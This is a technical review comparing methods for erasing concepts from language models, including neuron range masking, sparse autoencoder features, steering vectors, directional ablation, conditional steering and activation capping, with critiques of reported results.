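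A fairer test would compare the methods at equal suppression of the target. This requires a way to adjust APP's strength, such as raising its factor to a power. With a power of three, an activation with π = 0.8 would keep 0.8% of its value instead of 20%, and a neuron whose activations don't distinguish DBPedia's 14 classes would keep 80% instead of 93%. If the auxiliary losses stayed small as the power increased, that would show that APP's advantage comes from choosing the right activations.

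## Ranges on sparse autoencoder features

APP often leaves the target class largely intact when it edits a model's own neurons, because many of those neurons have similar activations on several classes. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might be better units to edit.

### How an SAE rewrites a hidden state

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Its encoder turns the hidden state h into activations for a large number of features, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few that are active:

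fᵢ = eᵢ · h + bᵢ if this exceeds feature i's threshold, and 0 otherwise

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder weights of feature i, and bᵢ and c are constants. SAEs are trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately with few active features. Fereidouni and colleagues tested SAEs that replace Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 neurons with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which 93 to 285 are active at a time on average. To erase a class, they edit the feature activations, and the decoder builds the hidden state from the edited values.

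If SAE features were specific enough to one class, full masking, which switches off whole features, should work about as well as range masking. Switching off a feature that was active only on business texts, for example, would erase part of the Business concept without affecting any other class. Zero is also a natural value for an SAE feature, because most features are at zero on most inputs.

### Measuring how separate the classes are

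To test whether SAE features are cleaner, Fereidouni and colleagues introduced a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. For k classes, let fᵢ now stand for the distribution of a unit's activations on class i, M for the average of these distributions, and H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Then

JSD = H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)

score = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the average number of bits of information that one activation provides about the text's class, if all classes are equally common. Suppose there are two classes. If a unit has the same distribution on both, M is identical to each of them, so JSD and the score are both 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, every activation identifies the class, so JSD is one bit and the score is 1. Two equally wide bell curves score about 0.37 if their centres are 0.9 standard deviations apart, and about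 0.70 if they are two apart.

Averaging over all units in the layer gives these scores:

| Model | Units | Active at a time | Parts of speech | AG-News | Emotions | DBPedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | own neurons | all | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma | 16k features | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma | 16k features | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
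| Gemma | 65k features | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| Gemma | 65k features | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek | own neurons | all | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek | SAE features | not given | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scores higher than the model's own neurons on every dataset. Part of the gain may come from a rule that gives a unit a perfect score whenever all its activations belong to one class. A feature that is active on only one sports story would score 1. Ordinary neurons are active on every text, so they can't benefit from this rule. Wider and sparser SAEs probably have more of these rarely active features, which could explain some of their advantage too. Weighting each feature by how often it is active would reduce the problem.

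Classes share many of their most active units even with SAEs. For parts of speech, all four classes share about 38% of Gemma's salient neurons, compared with about 18% of the salient features in the 16k SAE. With other cut-offs for salience, the overlap was 42% to 52% for neurons, 19% to 26% for 16k features and 13% to 17% for 65k features.

A high separability score also doesn't guarantee that a range will separate particular texts. Fereidouni and colleagues list the activations of three well-separated units on six AG-News stories with mixed topics. A Business story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract activates one 16k feature at 20.15 and one 65k feature at 61.67. A World story about a hurricane near Grand Cayman activates the same features at 19.02 and 62.22. On either feature, a range that contained one story's activation would almost certainly contain the other's.

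### Erasing classes through features

Four Gemma SAEs, five datasets and two combined scores (accuracy and confidence) give 40 comparisons between SAE features and the model's own neurons. The table shows how often each method scored better on the features than on the neurons.

| Method | Accuracy, out of 20 | Confidence, out of 20 | Total, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| APP | 19 | 19 | 38 |
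| Adaptive dampening | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Range masking | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Full masking | 15 | 4 | 19 |

Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs allow more precise control, especially with partial methods (those that don't switch units off completely). This is clearly right for APP and AURA, which both account for the other classes' activations. Range masking, which ignores them, benefited from SAE features only slightly more often than full masking did.

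The table covers the 65k SAE with 93 active features. Each cell gives the loss of accuracy on the target, then the average loss on the auxiliary concepts.

| Dataset | APP, own neurons | APP, features | Range masking, features | Full masking, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.276, 0.051 | 0.581, 0.278 | 0.676, 0.624 | 0.676, 0.676 |
| AG-News | 0.356, 0.008 | 0.624, 0.022 | 0.672, 0.085 | 0.674, 0.071 |
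| Emotions | 0.066, 0.015 | 0.268, 0.036 | 0.414, 0.268 | 0.415, 0.295 |
| DBPedia | 0.126, 0.013 | 0.411, 0.012 | 0.412, 0.159 | 0.413, 0.138 |
| Named entities | 0.092, 0.012 | 0.541, 0.033 | 0.552, 0.054 | 0.553, 0.171 |

On SAE features, APP no longer leaves most of the target accuracy intact. On DBPedia, all the methods lowered target accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, so they probably removed nearly all of it. That would mean Gemma had labelled only about 41% of the texts correctly before the intervention. APP was very selective, lowering accuracy on the other 13 classes by 1.2 points.

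On named entities, range masking protected auxiliary accuracy much better than full masking, but on AG-News and DBPedia it did slightly worse. Across all four SAEs, range masking beat full masking on 38 of the 40 combined scores, though often by a small margin.

The confidence results suggest why switching off whole features is so harmful. On AG-News, full masking lowered auxiliary accuracy by only 0.071, but it lowered confidence by 0.434 on the target class and 0.428 on the auxiliary classes. These nearly equal losses suggest that masking removed almost all the model's confidence in every class. Some salient features may represent that a class label comes next, and removing them would make every label improbable, even if the correct one stayed ahead of the others. One 16k feature in the paper could be an example, since its activations lie between about 400 and 560 across all four AG-News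 classes.

A range wouldn't protect such a feature, because its values are nearly the same on the target class and the other classes. AURA would leave it almost unchanged, and APP would remove only about a quarter of its activation. These differences would fit the ranking of the methods, although nobody has yet checked what the salient features represent.

Ranges can also fail to exclude anything when a feature is often inactive. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on a fifth of business texts and 0 on the rest. With the zeros included, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from −8 to 12. Range masking would remove every activation up to 12, whatever the text's topic. The paper does not specify whether the researchers included zeros when setting the ranges.

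For ordinary text, ranges remain very useful. The table shows the rise in Gemma's perplexity for DBPedia targets.

| Units | Active at a time | Full masking | Range masking | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own neurons | all | 10.922 | 0.700 | 0.076 |
| 16k features | 116 | 5.639 | 0.446 | 0.140 |
| 16k features | 285 | 9.510 | 0.958 | 0.167 |
| 65k features | 93 | 3.892 | 0.446 | 0.114 |
| 65k features | 197 | 6.203 | 0.335 | 0.083 |

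With either size of SAE, range masking raised perplexity at most about an eighth as much as full masking did, so ranges are still needed even with cleaner features. APP raised perplexity even less, but across all datasets it raised it more on features than on neurons in 14 of 20 comparisons. This is an acceptable trade-off for the stronger erasure, since the largest rise was 0.882.

The scores also seem to exclude the accuracy lost by inserting the SAE. On parts of speech, full masking lowered target and auxiliary accuracy by the same amount, which suggests that accuracy fell to zero. The drops of 0.583 to 0.680, depending on the SAE, were therefore probably the starting accuracies with each SAE in place. Without an SAE, full masking lowered Gemma's accuracy by 0.710, so the unmodified model's accuracy must have been at least 0.710. Imperfect reconstruction therefore probably lowered accuracy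 by at least 3 to 13 points before the researchers erased anything.

### Higher costs in DeepSeek

In the DeepSeek-R1 model, SAE features made erasure much more selective on most datasets, but every method also did more damage to ordinary text.

| Dataset | APP accuracy score, neurons | APP accuracy score, features | APP perplexity rise, neurons | APP perplexity rise, features | Range masking perplexity rise, neurons | Range masking perplexity rise, features |
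|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.185 | 0.307 | 0.269 | 7.077 | 0.722 | 15.374 |
| AG-News | 0.184 | 0.487 | 0.182 | 4.244 | 1.100 | 8.247 |
| Emotions | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 1.320 | 0.427 | 1.926 |
| DBPedia | 0.155 | 0.651 | 0.133 | 1.515 | 1.191 | 2.715 |
| Named entities | 0.089 | 0.567 | 0.043 | 3.393 | 1.315 | 11.409 |

With APP, the perplexity rise was 11 to 79 times larger on features than on neurons. Full masking raised perplexity even more, by up to 31. Range masking still achieved a better accuracy score on features than on neurons for all five datasets, so here too the features allowed more selective erasure.

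The SAE's reconstruction error can't be the main cause. If the figures include that error, it should add roughly the same amount to every result, and the smallest rise was only 1.320. The features may instead fit this model poorly. The SAE comes from LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the model here is a version of Llama further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. If the developers trained this SAE on the original Llama, some features may no longer capture the same concepts. Running the same test on the original model would show whether this matters.

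The damage to ordinary text may be acceptable in a system that only assigns labels. If the model also writes text, the operator would need to switch the intervention on only for classification.

### What the correlation pools

Fereidouni and colleagues found that erasure was more selective where separability was higher. The correlation between the separability score and the combined accuracy score was 0.771 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. They argue that separability reliably predicts selective erasure and that partial methods make better use of it.

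The correlation pools 35 points, one for each combination of dataset and set of units in the separability table. Ten points come from the models' own neurons, which have low separability and low accuracy scores. The other 25 come from SAEs, which usually score higher on both. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect any difference between neurons and SAE features, such as sparsity or having zero as a natural value. Among the 25 SAE points, the correlation falls to about 0.56.

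News topics are easier to separate than emotions, but Gemma also starts with higher accuracy on them, which raises the maximum possible score. Comparing Gemma's four SAEs within each dataset removes most of this effect, and the correlation falls to about 0.3. For parts of speech, the SAE with the lowest separability (0.425) has the highest average score for partial methods.

DeepSeek's results on Emotions show how low starting accuracy can limit a method's score. The SAE more than doubled separability, from 0.291 to 0.643, yet APP's accuracy score fell slightly. All five methods lowered target accuracy by 0.098, which was probably all the accuracy the model had with the SAE in place and is less than the 0.17 expected from guessing among six emotions. With so little accuracy to remove, no method could have scored well, however separable the features were.

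The difference between 0.771 and 0.657 is also weak evidence that partial methods make better use of separability, because averaging four methods smooths out some noise, which tends to raise a correlation. Range masking alone has a correlation of 0.702, not much above full masking's 0.657. Full masking ignores the distributions, so its fairly strong correlation suggests that other differences between the units affect the results.

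To test whether separability has a causal effect, researchers could edit either the most or the least separable features within one SAE and one dataset, matching the two groups for number of features, average activation and how often they are active. If separability itself matters, editing the more separable group should do less harm for the same suppression of the target.

### Features built from groups of units

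SAEs learn their features from scratch, and other methods build them from units the model already has. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of feed-forward units that tend to be active together. They collected the units' activations on many tokens in a matrix A and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, made of a few units with different weights. Y records how strongly each feature contributes to each token, and its entries can't be negative. This makes it easy to see which texts produced a feature.

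The researchers then amplified these features while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. The new features beat SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled sentences. Each feature's score is its best result across 14 settings, so the scores reflect performance after tuning.

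An experiment on weekdays in GPT-2 Large is more relevant to erasure. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for all seven days share a core group of units, and that each day also has exclusive units. Amplifying the core group raised the scores (logits) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's exclusive units raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed those of the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6.

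This suggests a simple alternative to ranges, which is to edit only the exclusive units. It might not work for every class. Tuesday's exclusive units raised "Tuesday" by just 0.5 and lowered the other days by 2.2 to 3.3, so they seem to act mainly by suppressing alternatives. The experiment only amplified units, and switching them off may not have the opposite effect. The method's main evaluations used at most 400 features, far fewer than the SAEs have.

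### Splitting neurons without losing accuracy

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid reconstruction error by splitting each neuron into parts that add up to the original. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation, and group inputs with similar contributions. They then divide the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one for each group.

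For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a + 2b + c, where a is active on business texts, b on technology texts and c on both. DUNE could split it into 2a + 0.5c and 2b + 0.5c. The neuron's activation is 3 on a business text where a = c = 1 and b = 0, and also 3 on a technology text where b = c = 1 and a = 0, so no range could tell them apart. The subunits have values of 2.5 and 0.5 on the business text, and 0.5 and 2.5 on the technology text. Switching off the first subunit would therefore affect the business text much more than the technology text.

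Most of the evidence comes from image models. In DINOv2, DUNE made units more coherent and kept classification accuracy at 84.3%, while replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions lowered it by up to seven points. In a test of removing one object, such as a cake, from image captions, switching off all the subunits that supported the object removed it from 69% of captions, compared with 19% for the original neurons. But only 56% of the other objects stayed in the captions, compared with 78% for the original neurons. Although an exact split preserves the model's normal behavior before an edit, it doesn't guarantee that the edit will be selective.

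In two small language models, Bağcı and colleagues again preserved the original activations, but some SAEs did better on tests of whether each unit had a clear meaning. Bağcı and colleagues did not test erasure in these models. DUNE also splits the output of a single feed-forward block, so a residual-stream neuron could still mix concepts from all the other blocks.

In the same paper, researchers trained several types of SAE three times each on the same image data, changing only the random starting point, and measured how similar the matched features were. Similarity was 87% for a type designed to be stable and 81% for another common type, but only 13% for JumpReLU, the type that Fereidouni and colleagues used. The low figure may not apply to Gemma or DeepSeek, because the JumpReLU SAE in the image test reconstructed activations almost perfectly but had unusually incoherent features. Still,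 an erasure result might depend on which features a particular training run found. Repeating the range experiments on several SAEs that differ only in their random starting points would show how much it does.

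## Ranges compared and combined with steering vectors

Range masking changes each neuron separately, and only when its activation is within a certain range. A steering vector is a direction added to the whole hidden state, usually in the same amount for every input. Haider and colleagues compared the two methods in Llama and then combined them.

### One shift for every text

The usual recipe is a difference in means. For a target class such as Business,

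r = mean hidden state on Business texts − mean hidden state on all other texts

x′ = x + a × r

where x is the hidden state and a sets the strength. A negative a pushes the model away from the target. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the recipe to a 2023 method that used pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later versions average over many examples to get a more robust vector.

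Suppose a hidden state has only two neurons, with a mean of (3, 1) on Business texts and (1, 2) on the others. The steering vector is then (2, −1). A strength of −1 moves the average Business text onto the average of the others, and a strength of −2 moves it twice as far. The table compares a strength of −2 with range masking, assuming standard deviations of 0.5 on Business texts and a range width of τ = 1.

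| Text | Original | After steering | After range masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business story | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Sports story | (0, 2) | (−4, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Sci/Tech story | (3.2, 3) | (−0.8, 5) | (0, 3) |

Steering moves all three stories by (−4, 2), including the Sports story, which is unrelated to Business. Range masking changes each story differently.

An advantage of a shared shift is that it preserves every difference between texts at the layer where it is applied. Just before a linear classification head, it would only add a constant to each class's score. That could lower the Business score enough that the classifier stops predicting Business, while barely affecting its choice among the other classes. If the shift is applied in the middle of a network, later layers respond to it less predictably, so the side effects have to be measured.

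### The comparison in Llama

Haider and colleagues computed the steering vector from average representations of the texts and added it at layer 14 of Llama's 28 layers. They used a strength of −2, which suppressed the target more precisely than the other values they tried. For range masking, they used τ = 1 on the full hidden state. The table shows the changes on AG-News.

| Target | Target accuracy, steering | Target accuracy, ranges | Auxiliary accuracy, steering | Auxiliary accuracy, ranges | Perplexity, steering | Perplexity, ranges |
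|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −0.033 | −0.950 | −0.156 | −0.188 | +1.253 | +0.593 |
| Sports | −0.983 | −0.975 | −0.011 | −0.338 | +0.955 | +0.703 |
| Business | −1.000 | −0.912 | −0.350 | −0.287 | +0.880 | +0.573 |
| Sci/Tech | −0.983 | −0.887 | −0.033 | −0.392 | +1.364 | +0.684 |

Steering failed on World, where it harmed the other classes more than the target. Apart from its higher perplexity, steering was comparable to range masking on Business and better on Sports and Sci/Tech, although the researchers judge the two methods comparable on all three. Erasing Sports with steering lowered accuracy on the other classes by about one point, compared with 34 points for range masking. On Sci/Tech, steering suppressed the target more and did less than a tenth of the damage.

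Steering also preserved auxiliary confidence better, changing it by between −0.09 and +0.04, while range masking lowered it by 0.20 to 0.36. On ordinary text, however, steering raised perplexity 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as range masking did.

The samples were small, with about 60 test texts per class for steering and 80 for range masking, judging by the accuracy figures. The six-point difference in auxiliary accuracy on Business could therefore easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of more than 30 points on Sports and Sci/Tech.

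The World class has a usable steering direction, which the vector computed from average representations missed. When Haider and colleagues computed the vector from the last token instead, steering lowered accuracy on World by 94 points and on the other classes by only 2.5. This result contradicts their explanation of the earlier failure, which was that World has no clear steering direction.

### Steering only the neurons in range

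The next experiment combined the two methods. The researchers added each neuron's component of the steering vector only if that neuron's activation lay in the target concept's range. The table compares this with ordinary steering, and both use the last-token vector.

| Target | Target accuracy, steering | Target accuracy, combined | Auxiliary accuracy, steering | Auxiliary accuracy, combined | Perplexity, steering | Perplexity, combined |
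|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −0.938 | −0.900 | −0.025 | −0.008 | +3.817 | +1.225 |
| Sports | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.275 | −0.137 | +5.721 | +1.825 |
| Business | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.233 | −0.329 | +2.196 | +0.921 |
| Sci/Tech | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.442 | −0.562 | +4.665 | +1.324 |

The ranges removed between 58% and 72% of the rise in perplexity and barely weakened target suppression. They did not make steering more selective between news topics. Auxiliary accuracy improved for World and Sports but worsened for Business and Sci/Tech, and the average accuracy loss rose from 24 to 26 points.

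This mixed result makes sense if applying the same shift to every text preserved some distinctions between texts. When the shift depends on each neuron's value, two auxiliary texts can receive different shifts, which may blur the difference between them. The lower perplexity is less surprising, since ranges also limited the damage to Wikipedia text when the intervention set neurons to zero.

The choice of vector mattered more than the ranges did. Switching to the last-token vector made steering work on World, but it raised the auxiliary loss from 1 point to 28 on Sports and from 3 to 44 on Sci/Tech. It also raised perplexity 2.5 to 6 times as much as the first vector had. One likely reason is that the last-token vector is longer. Information about the label probably concentrates at the last token, so the difference between class means is larger there, and the same strength of −2 produces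 a bigger shift. A weaker setting might have worked on World without the extra damage.

For every class, at least one of the two vectors suppressed the target about as much as range masking did, or more, and harmed the other classes less. Choosing the vector for each class after seeing the results biases the comparison toward steering, but these experiments still give no reason to prefer range masking to a well-chosen steering vector for keeping similar classes apart.

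### Removing the direction entirely

Haider and colleagues also tried directional ablation, which removes the hidden state's component along the steering direction, as INLP does with the directions its classifiers use. Perplexity rose by between 902 and 1,068 points, from a baseline of about 7. Accuracy fell to zero on every target class and by at least 92 points on the other classes. The MMLU score dropped from 0.53 to about 0.32, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

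Haider and colleagues used an unusual set-up, but its most obvious difference from the standard method is a poor explanation for the collapse of the whole model. They edited only layer 14, whereas *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard method as removing the direction at every layer and every token. Editing fewer layers should weaken the intervention, because later layers can rebuild the missing component. This could explain a failure to suppress the target, but not the collapse.

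A second difference, how the layer is chosen, may matter more. The standard procedure computes candidate directions at many layers and selects one, so researchers have a chance to reject a harmful direction. They lose that chance if they fix the layer in advance.

The size of the edit is another possible cause. Steering shifts every token by the same amount, but ablation shifts each token by however much of the direction it contains, which can be very large for some tokens. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), all transformers examined so far have a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal, concentrated at one token position. Suppose one coordinate there is 1,000, the other 3,071 are around 1, and the steering direction has a component of 0.3 along the large one. Ablation would shift the hidden state by about 300, while the ordinary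 coordinates together have a length of only about 55.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much damage such an edit could do. Setting these few values to zero raised perplexity above 4,700 in one model and to infinity in another, but replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Llama. A simple test would be to repeat the ablation without editing the token that carries the massive activations.

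Zero can be a bad value for a direction, as it can be for a neuron. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees that the hidden state stays meaningful after ablation, and reports that one model produced nonsense. Setting the component along the direction to its average on auxiliary texts would be a fairer comparison with steering than setting it to zero.

### Steering only under a condition

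Activation ranges are one way to decide when to intervene. Another is conditional steering, which makes a single decision for the whole hidden state. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes CAST, a method meant to make a model refuse certain requests without refusing everything. CAST compares the hidden state on the prompt with a condition vector and, if the match is close enough, adds a behaviour vector at every later step. The results depend heavily on the settings.

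*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces this on-off decision with a shift that grows with a probe's estimate of how strongly the text shows the unwanted behaviour. This method, DSAS, balanced reducing toxic language and preserving the model's abilities better than CAST did. A condition can also set the direction of the shift. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), the direction depended on whether the model seemed to be processing a valid or an invalid argument. This raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 points.

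All of these methods still shift every neuron once they intervene. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added a second decision for each neuron, and tested activation ranges as one way to make it. They compared three rules, or gates:

- The range gate shifts a neuron if its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean on unwanted text.
- The posterior gate shifts it if the activation is more likely on unwanted text than on wanted text, with a bell curve fitted to each.
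- The separability gate ignores the current activation and shifts only neurons that reliably distinguish the two kinds of text.

Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3 on unwanted text and 2 on wanted text, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The range gate would shift it on about 99% of unwanted texts but also on 93% of wanted ones. The posterior gate would shift it only when its activation is above 2.5, which happens on 69% of unwanted texts and 31% of wanted ones.

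The experiments used Gemma-3 (4 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (1.7 billion). One task was to reduce toxic continuations of provocative prompts, as judged by a classifier. The other was to stop the models writing about seven everyday concepts, such as football and babies, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that worked best without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the average probability of correct MMLU answers by more than 3%.

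The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations and, for concept removal, the percentage of the original concept score that remained. Lower is better for both. Without intervention, toxicity was 6.52% in Gemma and 6.42% in Qwen.

| Task | Model | Condition | No neuron gate | Range gate | Posterior gate | Posterior and separability gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Gemma | CAST | 3.70 | 4.52 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
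| Toxicity | Gemma | DSAS | 3.52 | 3.80 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity | Qwen | CAST | 3.56 | 2.52 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity | Qwen | DSAS | 4.06 | 2.60 | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| Concept removal | Gemma | CAST | 64.66 | 61.82 | 46.36 | 49.45 |
| Concept removal | Gemma | DSAS | 67.96 | 75.76 | 56.20 | 53.05 |
| Concept removal | Qwen | CAST | 66.78 | 70.55 | 61.83 | 61.35 |
| Concept removal | Qwen | DSAS | 66.38 | 67.20 | 60.36 | 59.24 |

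The posterior gate beat the range gate in all eight settings, and the range gate did worse than no neuron gate in five of them. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute the range gate's weakness to the overlap between activations on wanted and unwanted text.

This is a stricter test than the combined experiment in Llama, where the ranges reduced the total amount of steering and some of the fall in perplexity may have come from weaker steering overall. In this test, a gate that keeps perplexity lower allows a stronger shift within the same limits, but ranges still gave no consistent gain. One reason may be that ranges help most on harmless text, and CAST and DSAS already leave most of that text alone. A range gate might help more with unconditional steering.

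The best result, 0.48% toxicity, came close to the limit on MMLU loss, with the probability of a correct answer falling by 2.9%. Perplexity rose by 3%. The researchers chose each strength using the same results they reported, so new prompts would probably give slightly weaker results.

### Keeping activations within their usual limits

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), uses a range in the opposite way. Range masking changes activations inside the range of an unwanted concept. Capping changes them only when they leave the range of normal behaviour. It works along a single direction v, which separates a chatbot's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play:

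h′ = h − v × min(h · v − t, 0)

Capping raises the hidden state's position along v to the limit t if it is below t, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a limit of 4, a position of 2.5 becomes 4 and a position of 6 stays at 6. A position of 3.99 moves by only 0.01, so capping avoids the sudden jumps that range masking makes at the edges of a range.

The researchers set the limits using 912,000 responses and found that the 25th percentile worked best. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, leaving a success rate of roughly 26% to 36%.

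They measured side effects on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and found no loss of performance at the best setting. This is a broader check than perplexity alone. But they chose the layers and limits using the same kinds of test, and ranked settings by the sum of the four changes, so a gain on one benchmark could offset a loss on another.

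Capping also depends on new text resembling the text used to set the limits. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in another language lies below the English limit, capping will change that state.

### A few neurons across many layers

A steering vector can also be much sparser. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), shifting four well-chosen dimensions of an attention head controlled a model more effectively than shifting all 128. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, by Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), extended this to small sets of neurons spread across layers. Their neurons are components of attention heads' outputs before those outputs enter the residual stream.

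The method, DSI, starts by comparing each neuron's average activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. It multiplies this difference by a gradient to estimate how much adding the difference would help the model answer correctly, and keeps the neurons with the highest estimates. An optimiser then repeatedly revises which neurons to shift and by how much. Once these shifts are final, DSI changes a neuron by the same amount whatever its current value, unlike range masking.

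The revisions matter because the effects of shifting neurons are not linear. In a task translating English words into French, the researchers varied the shifts to some of the 16 Llama neurons with the highest estimated benefit. The score of the correct word did not rise in proportion to the shift, and shifting some of these neurons lowered it. Pairs of neurons also interacted, which can happen when a later step multiplies their activations. If the activations are 3 and 2, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the product and raising the second by 1 adds 3, but raising both adds 6 rather than 5.

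This is a problem for range masking too, because it sets each neuron's range independently. The nonlinear curves also support the idea that a neuron's effect depends on its value, but they don't show that different ranges carry different concepts.

Across 12 tasks and three models, 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available, were enough for average accuracies of 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model and type of task. On the six Llama tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, accuracy was 0.02 without intervention, 0.57 with a dense steering vector at its best layer, and 0.89 with DSI. DSI's accuracy was 0.66 without the repeated revisions.

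These tests measured whether DSI could start a behaviour, but did not check whether the model could still do other tasks. The main evidence on side effects comes from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates how well responses express the intended concept, how well they follow the instruction and how fluent they are. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But the score combines all three ratings, so it doesn't show how much the intervention reduced fluency. Ernst and colleagues report neither perplexity nor MMLU scores.

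DSI often selected neurons that were not specific to one concept. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers examined 256-neuron interventions for 150 concepts that DSI had steered successfully, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of these interventions. Such neurons may help the model express many concepts, so switching them off to erase one could easily harm the others.
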